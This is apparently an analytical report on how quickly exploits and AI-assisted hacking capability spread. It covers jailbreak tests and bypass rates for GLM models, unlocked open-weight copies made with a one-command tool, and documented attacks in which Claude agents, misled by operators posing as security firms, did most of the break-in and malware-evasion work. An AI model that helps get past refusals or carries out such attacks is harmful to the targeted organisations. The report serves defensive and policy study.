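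When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work a user must add, and how easily attackers can obtain it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but it would rate zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, a jailbreak that gets a closed model to build exploits became less valuable once anyone could download GLM-5.3.

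### Safeguard tests on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It made each request directly and then with a jailbreak. For each model it tested, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

The best jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less useful. CAISI measured this by counting the relevant keywords in each response, and the jailbreak usually lowered the count. A test that counts only refusals would miss this. AISI's expert-made jailbreaks, by contrast, got answers nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. A novice who copies a prompt from a forum may therefore get much less from a model than an expert who writes a new one.

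The refusals disappeared when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten practical exploit-building tasks from *ExploitBench*. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark.

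Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it gave GLM-5.3 further refusal training and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. People who run the model themselves get only the refusal training.

| Tested by | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
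| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Claude Opus 4.7 | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused too often to finish the test |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Simple bypass techniques | Bypassed 64% to 100% of the time |
| Fasano and colleagues | Claude models with safeguards | The same techniques | Never bypassed |

Anthropic and CAISI used different requests and different ways of getting around refusals, so these results don't show that GLM-5.3 has weaker safeguards than GLM-5.2. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It also warned that its results are a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tried only prompts, not unlocked versions of the model.

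### Unlocked copies

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, has the most extensive count of unlocked models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for those published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 original unlocked models and 8,164 compressed copies, which run on cheaper hardware. An AI model sorted the results and no human checked its accuracy, so the totals are approximate. They also leave out private copies and models on other sharing sites.

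Le Fil IA reported on 30 September that unlocked versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating. The model's weights came out around 28 August, so the first unlocked copy took at most about 33 days to appear and could have appeared weeks earlier, though Le Fil IA is a weak source. 10a Labs did not measure the time between a model's release and its first unlocked copy.

Unlocking a model can be quick. One account published unlocked models from 72 families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. Large models probably take longer because they need more hardware. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the whole collection, whereas GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An unlocked version of a model as prominent as GLM-5.3 is therefore more likely to appear within days or a few weeks than after months.

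The delay before unlocked copies appear may hardly matter for exploit building, because GLM-5.2 already complied with requests to build exploits and unlocking reduces refusals without adding skill. The delay matters more for openly malicious requests, although unlocking does not always remove every refusal. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which unlocked models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some attackers did not wait for unlocked copies of GLM-5.2. Within nine days of its release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

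Unlocked models began appearing much faster after a developer released a free tool in late 2025 that unlocks a model with a single command. Unlocking had previously required a working knowledge of the model's internals. None of the unlocked models published in October 2025 were made with the tool, but 132 of those published in November were, or 55.5% of that month's total. The number of original unlocked models published each month rose from about 89 before the release to about 338 after it, and the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

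Use of unlocked models did not rise immediately when more of them became available. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended unlocked models, and it classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. This growth began before the unlocking tool existed and coincided with software that made such models easier to install. People seem to have been held back more by how hard the models were to use than by any shortage of them.

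Removing an unlocked model from the site where it first appeared rarely takes it out of circulation, because other people have usually copied it. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere. Hosting sites also struggle to identify models that break their rules, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). However, three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against accounts like these would reduce the supply more than acting against the many people who each unlock one model, though it would not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

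### What carries over to attack techniques

A jailbreak prompt is more like a finished exploit than a technique. People can use either without understanding it, and either can stop working when a developer makes a change. But customers of a closed model usually share the same version, so a prompt that works for one will often work for the rest, whereas an exploit has to fit the target's software version and settings. The shared version also makes jailbreaks faster to fix, because the model's developer can change one service, while a software company has to get a fix onto millions of separate machines.

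The 23 days that jailbreak prompts took to reach websites in 2023 can't be used to estimate how fast attack techniques spread, because those prompts needed no adaptation. Someone who reads about a new technique still has to make it work on another target, or have a model that can.

The unlocking tool is a closer parallel because it packaged an expert skill that other people could apply to new models. Within a month, it accounted for most newly unlocked models. A published harness for building exploits could spread as quickly, but its users would probably succeed less often, because an attacker usually cannot keep retrying against a live network the way someone can when unlocking a downloaded model.

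## How fast have exploits spread among human attackers?

In the best-studied cases where human attackers exploited a flaw after its patch came out, more than half of the first known attacks came within a month of the patch. Other groups then started using the same exploit between eight days and ten months later. But attackers don't exploit about 99% of disclosed flaws, and many keep using old exploits for years. Much of this delay is probably because few people have the skill to build exploits, so the historical figures become less reliable as AI models learn to build them.

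### Time to the first attack

The best-known figure is the mean time to exploit published by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. It is the average number of days from a patch to the first known attack on the flaw, with attacks before the patch counted as negative days. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the mean as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. It fell to −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

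The mean time from patch to exploit became negative because of zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. Studying patches faster could not have made it negative, because attackers can't work backwards from a patch that hasn't been released. Suppose a share *z* of the flaws are zero-days, which attackers first use *a* days before the patch on average, and attackers take *b* days after the patch to exploit the rest. The mean is then (1 − *z*)*b* − *za*. With invented values of 30 for *a* and 40 for *b*, raising the share of zero-days from 30% to 70% lowers the mean from 19 days to −9 days, even though no attacker has become faster.

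The share of zero-days rose. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) found that 58% of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 were zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that the share was 61% to 62% in the years before 2023 and 70% in 2023.

N-days are more relevant to how techniques spread, because attackers had public information to work from. Mandiant's figures show little change in how quickly attackers exploited them. In the sample that Metrick and colleagues studied, attackers exploited about 29% of the N-days within a week of the patch and 64% within a month. In 2023 the figures were 29% and 56%. The samples contain only about 25 and 41 N-days, which is too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

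Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant's analysts nevertheless concluded that attackers were exploiting N-days faster. The slowest cases may explain the disagreement. The 2018–19 sample included flaws that attackers first used in 2019, many years after the patch. One nine-year delay among 60 flaws adds about 55 days to the mean, which is most of the 63-day figure if Mandiant calculated it from the same flaws. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include such long delays. Part of the fall from 63 days to 5 may therefore come from how Mandiant chose the flaws.

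VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, measures something different. It lists every flaw for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in a given period, however old the flaw is. It counts from the day the flaw's entry appeared in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives these delays:

| First known attack after CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
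|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to 1 year | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median delay fell from 120 days to 80. An increase in zero-days can't explain this fall, because the share of flaws that attackers used by publication day also fell. Among flaws first used after that day, the median delay was just over a year in 2025 and well under a year in the first half of 2026. Either attackers moved to newer flaws or observers noticed attacks sooner.

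VulnCheck's delays for N-days are much longer than Mandiant's. Of the already published flaws that attackers first used in the first half of 2026, only 20% were attacked within 31 days of publication. One reason is that VulnCheck includes very old flaws. Another is that a third of the flaws on its list are in website management software, largely WordPress plugins, many of which have few users. Mandiant's figures are probably the better starting point for estimating the delay for a prominent flaw in widely used software.

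The starting date is also imperfect. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws had appeared in public advisories before their CVE entries, so VulnCheck could record an attack based on the advisory as if it had come before disclosure. Both companies can date only the first attack that somebody noticed, so the true delays are probably shorter.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit quickly has been steadier than these delays suggest. Garrity counts roughly 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 for the 2024 and 2025 groups. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number more than doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. But Rapid7 counted only new flaws with high severity ratings, so both trends could be real.

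### From the first attacker to the rest

Time to exploit says nothing about how soon other attackers follow the first one. A common way to describe this is the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969 to explain sales of new consumer goods:

d*N*/d*t* = (*p* + *qN*/*M*)(*M* − *N*)

Here *N* is the number of attackers who have adopted an exploit by time *t*, and *M* is the number who eventually will. The rate *p* covers independent adoption, for example by working from the patch, and *q* covers imitation. As more attackers use an exploit, others have more chances to buy it, copy it or recover it from an attacked machine.

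If nobody has the exploit at the start, half of the eventual adopters have it after ln(2 + *q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) days. When *p* is 0.01 per day and nobody imitates (*q* = 0), that takes 69 days. Raising *q* to 0.1 per day shortens it to 23 days. If a detailed publication also triples *p* to 0.03, it takes 13 days.

The size of the pool, *M*, does not affect this halfway time, but a larger pool produces its first attack sooner, after about 1/(*pM*) days. With *p* at 0.01, the first attack takes about a day with 100 attackers and about two and a half hours with 1,000. Mandiant's mean could therefore fall only because more people are trying, even if exploits spread between groups no faster than before.

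Imitation depends heavily on disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of up to 100,000. In the model, *q* stays close to zero while the few people who have an exploit keep it to themselves.

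Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied whether it matters how a flaw is disclosed. They compared flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone at once with those the discoverer first reported privately to the software's maker or to security companies. Their data came from intrusion alarms at 960 firms, and the later of their two papers used 2.4 billion alerts, according to their summary for an LSE blog.

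Attacks started sooner after immediate disclosure and reached a larger share of the possible targets. The earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total, and the later one, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), found no difference. Attacks also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders had acted sooner too, which led attackers to move to other flaws.

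The Bass model can represent the faster start with a higher *p*, but not the earlier end, because its adopters never stop and *M* never shrinks. A forecast of attacks also needs a term for patching, which steadily removes targets.

Immediate disclosure had a larger effect in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to respond to each one. This could matter now, since new CVE entries grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to Garrity. But the count of early attacks has stayed steady, so there is no sign yet that attackers have benefited.

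Skilled groups can imitate each other very quickly. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player that the North Korean group APT37 was using by 3 September 2017. The Russian group APT28 was using it within eight days of its disclosure in early 2018, and criminals and a second North Korean group followed within about a month. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 at least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch in late July, and three more attacked it afterwards.

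Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, find that the time between disclosure and use by several groups is shrinking. They think espionage groups linked to China have become better at sharing exploits. If so, part of the apparent speedup comes from cooperation, and each group may be no faster at building its own exploits.

### WannaCry, Citrix Bleed and Coruna

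On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released MS17-010, a patch for flaws in how Windows shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency already had an exploit for one of them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that exploit on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers and encrypt their files.

For the first 31 of those days, most attackers had only the patch, and there was no mass attack. WannaCry followed 28 days after the finished exploit became public. WannaCry's creators did not have to work out how to exploit Windows, which was the hardest part.

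Slow patching left attackers with many targets. Allodi and colleagues, whose model of attackers is discussed below, cite research showing that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If the same share of the remaining unpatched systems is patched each day, and 90% are patched after 180 days, then 47% are still unpatched after 59 days.

Exploitation of Citrix Bleed, a flaw in equipment that companies use for remote access, spread faster. A few attackers had been exploiting the flaw since late August 2023, and Citrix patched it on 10 October. About two weeks after the patch, security researchers published a working exploit, and widespread attacks followed within days. The attackers included criminals using the LockBit ransomware. The exploit was simple to use, and at the patching rate above, 84% of systems would still have been vulnerable after 14 days.

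Attacks also followed public code quickly in other cases. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018 and 2019 for which the first possible attacks came one or two days after someone published an exploit or proof of concept. But they selected these cases because they were fast, and note that public code does not always make attacks more likely or quicker.

Coruna is a set of 23 iPhone exploits, which attackers can combine into five complete chains. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three users. In February 2025, Google captured parts of it being used by a surveillance company's customer. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on many fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

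The kit therefore took roughly ten months to pass from the first known user to ordinary criminals. The true time could be longer, since Google can date only the uses it saw. Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. In January 2024, Apple fixed the newest flaw the kit used to enter phones, so the criminals were attacking people who had not updated their phones for nearly two years.

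An exploit can pass on techniques that remain useful after it stops working, at least to a buyer skilled enough to study it. The most advanced exploits the criminals received use unpublished methods for getting past the iPhone's defences, and Google warns that the groups can now adapt these methods to newly found flaws. One criminal deployment included a version meant for the developers, which exposed the exploits and their internal names.

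Criminals can also benefit from an exploit they never obtain, by taking over access from the group that used it to break in. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between a break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security says that Mandiant found such handovers in 9% of its 2025 investigations. Counting only the groups that have an exploit therefore misses some of the criminals who benefit from it.

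### Finding the same flaw independently

A second group can also gain an exploit by finding the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 give quite different rates for this kind of rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average.

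In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws were independently found by a second person within a year.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws that experts had selected for secret use, whereas Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to software makers, which many people look for in the same popular programs with similar tools. RAND also counted only flaws that became public, so it missed any that another group had found and kept secret. The true rate for valuable flaws could lie between the two estimates.

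At constant rates, these estimates imply that someone else would find 2% to 8% of a set of secret flaws within 129 days, the time between the announcements of Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. By historical standards, most flaws would therefore stay secret for a few months. A technique would be less likely to stay secret that long, because a rival could discover it while working on a different flaw.

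### Why attackers ignore most flaws

The cases above are exceptional. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. In Garrity's data, the number of newly exploited flaws equaled 2.7% of the number of new CVE entries in late 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A forecast based on WannaCry or Citrix Bleed would greatly overestimate the danger from an ordinary flaw.

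Published exploit code usually leads to no known attack. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit or proof of concept, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security. For 2025, VulnCheck counted such code for 10,480 new flaws, about 25 times as many as attackers were known to have used. Much of the growth in public code came from AI, and some of that code didn't work.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this neglect by the cost of building exploits. They model criminals who attack many machines at once and already have an exploit that works. A new exploit costs *C* to build, and each machine brings in revenue *r*. There are *N* machines in total. The old exploits can reach a share *θ* of them, and adding the new one raises this share to *θ*′. Patches remove targets at rate *λ*, and the attacker discounts future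 income at rate *δ*. The best time to introduce the new exploit is then:

*T*\* = (1/*δ*) ln[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*))(*θ*′ − *θ*)*N*]

The first term in the brackets, *C*/*r*, is the number of machines needed to cover the cost of the work. The second term reflects how many extra machines the new exploit reaches. The attacker waits longer if the exploit is expensive and moves sooner if it reaches many new machines. If the new flaw affects the same version of the same program, *θ*′ equals *θ* and the second term is zero. The attacker then has little reason to build a second exploit until the first stops paying. The formula applies only while the expression in brackets is at least 1.

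Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, which they collected in July 2013. In pairs of attacks on similar machines, the second attack did not become as likely to target a new flaw as the old one until about 800 days after the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of the pairs involved the same exploit. The results also supported the prediction that attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit.

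The evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled people could be supplying everyone else and not have time to write more exploits. Attackers might also have trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The data are old and come from one security company, and the statistical model accounts for only about 13% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached.

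The theory also covers only mass attackers. It doesn't apply to APT28, which picked up the Flash exploit within eight days and was not trying to recover its costs from thousands of home computers. A few well-funded groups can adopt new exploits quickly while ordinary criminals are slow to replace their old ones.

### Which base rates still hold when an AI can write the exploit?

These figures all come from before anyone could download a model as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3. Mandiant's series ends in 2025, and Kutscher does not think AI directly caused that year's breaches. VulnCheck's latest data end in June 2026, about two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Whether a historical delay will last therefore depends on what caused it.

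The time needed to write an exploit is the delay least likely to last. Ablon and Bogart found that experts took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that public exploits appeared an average of 37 days after the patch. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have each built a Firefox exploit in 12 hours or less.

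AI models should speed up attacks most for flaws that are hard to exploit. In 2023, attackers quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin once an exploit was available. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's security equipment, even though it got immediate attention and people published exploits for it. Mandiant's analysts attributed the delay to the defences an attacker had to get past, Help Net Security reports. A model that can get past such defences could make exploits for hard flaws spread more like those for easy ones. Attacks on easy flaws have less room to speed up because they already began within hours or days.

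Slow patching will probably last longer, because a better exploit does not make companies install fixes sooner. It also limits how much attackers gain from speed. At the patching rate used above, 99% of systems are still vulnerable after one day and 68% after 30 days, so attacking on the first day instead of the thirtieth would give an attacker less than 50% more targets. Organisations that patch within a week or two would lose much more from faster attacks, since they used to be safe by the time most attacks began. New US government guidance calls for patching some of the most dangerous flaws within three days.

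Attackers have so far used about the same share of AI-discovered flaws as of all flaws, roughly 1%. Garrity tracked 1,061 flaws that AI discovered and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). Only one of the 14 was among the 126 CVE entries from Anthropic's programme to find flaws with Mythos Preview. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after disclosure, so the number used will rise. These figures also reflect AI helping people find flaws, which is different from AI helping attackers exploit them.

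I would expect the share to rise more slowly than the cost of exploits falls.

Attackers ignored most of the 2025 flaws that had public exploit code. This suggests that many flaws are not worth attacking, however easy it is, because they affect too few machines or give attackers too little control.

As *C*, the cost of building an exploit, falls, attackers should become less reluctant to build new ones. As *C* approaches zero, the model that Allodi and colleagues propose turns into the older picture of an attacker who may use any flaw at any time. Only one pair of flaws in their data hints at this. Attackers used both flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts should be rare, but the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first and so took almost no work to build. Attackers would still have to find targets and avoid detection. Allodi and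 colleagues treat these running costs as negligible compared with *C*, and that assumption fails if *C* is close to zero.

The rediscovery rates from 2017 are probably too low for flaws that AI models can find. Different people running the same model on the same program are likely to find some of the same flaws, as researchers with similar tools did in the records Herr and colleagues studied. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for AI models, so even the 15% to 20% estimate is better treated as a minimum for popular open-source software.

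Coruna may remain a useful guide to how exploits for the best-defended products spread. GLM-5.3 failed to build a complete attack on Chrome in Epoch AI's experiment, and an iPhone exploit chain also has to get through several layers of defence. As long as downloadable models can't build such chains, most criminals will have to wait for someone to sell, leak or lose one.

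## When do less skilled attackers start to use what the models can do?

Less skilled attackers appear to have been running whole break-ins with AI models by spring 2026, a little over a year after researchers demonstrated this on test networks. Better-prepared attackers took five to eight months. Most known attacks used familiar methods, and where the model is known, it was usually Anthropic's Claude. No public report appears to link a real attack to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or a Kimi model, but this is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using them, because someone who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no record with its developer.

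### What remains after the exploit works

A laboratory test ends when the exploit works, but a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A criminal then has to turn whatever they steal into money, and a spy has to find the useful documents among the stolen ones.

AI has helped with some of these steps far more than others. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are the shares that used Claude for five kinds of work:

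| Work | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare. The last figure may be low partly because many of them never got inside a network. In the second half of the year, requests to build tools became less common, while requests to list a victim's accounts or extract data automatically became more common.

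More recent cases show what AI can do at each step. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The criminal's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A Russian espionage group used AI to register web domains, set up servers and send phishing emails. Its agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. This rewriting could matter more than a new exploit, because defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers into slow, expensive rebuilding.

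AI has had less effect on how attackers make money. It can sort stolen files and suggest a ransom, but Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

### Attacks since 2025

The clearest case of a low-skilled user is a British ransomware seller described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The seller had been advertising since at least January 2025 and charged $400 to $1,200. Claude wrote the encryption and the code for evading security software, and Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired either without help. But the seller supplied the ransomware to other criminals, and Anthropic does not describe any break-ins.

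The same report describes a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Anthropic later dated these findings to June 2025. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and helped with the break-ins. It also analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The attacker was probably not a beginner, since Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated and the attacker had given Claude a file of detailed methods to follow.

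In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The operators were well funded and professionally organised, so the campaign is poor evidence about what novices can do.

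Trend Micro, a security company, reports that another group compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped the group from the first break-in through to moving between machines, according to leaked conversations.

In spring 2026, a single politically motivated, French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had broken into at least 14. Claude agents did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. Claude also helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. Anthropic presents this as a case of AI raising a low-level attacker to the standard of a well-resourced group.

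Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic also disrupted several suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. One attack went from a stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours. Anthropic says the people directing such attacks often may not understand the systems they are attacking. It bases this judgement on the attackers' conversations with Claude, but someone who delegates a task may still be able to do it.

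Two of the Chinese-speaking operators in another of the disrupted operations were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

The attack on Taiwan's government came in early July 2026. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, in 12 waves over roughly four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The operation later reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies,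 according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

Dream did not name the victim, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Taiwan confirmed the attack a day after Dream's report. The evidence about the attackers is weaker. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) cites the Financial Times for a suspected Chinese link, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed one. The attackers probably had considerable skill, since they built their system from two open-source agent projects, Hermes and OpenClaw, and added their own decision-making software.

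Hermes and OpenClaw are open-source agent harnesses that can run different models, so using them does not imply using an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was available when the attack took place, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had not yet been released.

Criminals are interested in open-weight models. They have discussed jailbreaking GLM-5.2 on forums, and an analyst quoted by Axios says they can now build tools from it that they used to buy from one another. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks was poor, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. GLM-5.2 is known to have been used in at least one real incident, but for defense. Axios reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate a breach after American models refused to help.

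### The delay after the first demonstration

January 2025 is a reasonable starting date for attacks that spread through a network. That month, *Incalmo* (2025) showed that a language model could break into a simulated network, move between its machines and steal data without human help. Existing systems struggled with this, so the researchers had the model plan in broad steps and left the detailed work to specialised agents. This worked in most of their test networks.

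| Attack | Date | Months after *Incalmo* | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | June 2025 | 5 | One criminal, probably with some skill |
| Espionage against about 30 targets | September 2025 | 8 | State-sponsored professionals |
| Mexican government bodies | December 2025 | 11 | A hacker group |
| European political organisations | Spring 2026 | 14 to 16 | One hacktivist |
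| Taiwanese government | July 2026 | 18 | Unidentified, probably skilled |

These delays measure the adoption lag only roughly. The June 2025 attacker directed Claude closely, so that case resembles *Incalmo* less than the later ones do. Earlier attacks may have gone undetected. Models improved a great deal over the same 18 months, so some attackers may have been waiting for a better model rather than for a way to use the existing ones.

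The next delay could be shorter because attack frameworks are now easier to get. In November 2025, Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had built its own. By September 2026, several of the operations Anthropic disrupted were running on public frameworks such as PentAGI, or modified versions of them.

We don't yet know how long less skilled attackers will take to start using models to exploit well-defended software such as browsers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around 28 August, making them available to anyone with enough hardware. By 5 December, about 99 days later, no attack of this kind had been publicly confirmed. Attackers were quicker with easier targets. The hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the students' exploits for network equipment both came from Claude models weaker than Claude Mythos Preview.

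### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials, unlike reports of real attacks, can show what similar people would have done without AI. The first large trial found that AI gave little benefit. AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run it between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants then attempted three complete attacks, which covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

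On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the speed gains for novices.

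The trial was probably too small to detect a moderate benefit. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. At completion rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points, so a true gain of 18 points could easily look like chance. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times. Someone with an unlocked model would meet fewer refusals.

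The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The models in the second study were about six months newer and worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat, so the effects of these changes can't be separated by comparing the two studies. The switch to agents may have mattered a lot. A criminal was already using Claude Code for extortion three months before the trial began, so a trial of chatbots probably understated what a determined beginner could do even then. But the second study did not test novices directly. One model also benefited from changes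 that an earlier model had left on a target, which may have made some challenges look easier than they were.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested people working with an agent. They matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). One person in each pair could use Claude Code with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated network, and experts scored the security problems each participant demonstrated.

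| Result | With AI | Without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of problems demonstrated | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Demonstrated a problem on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

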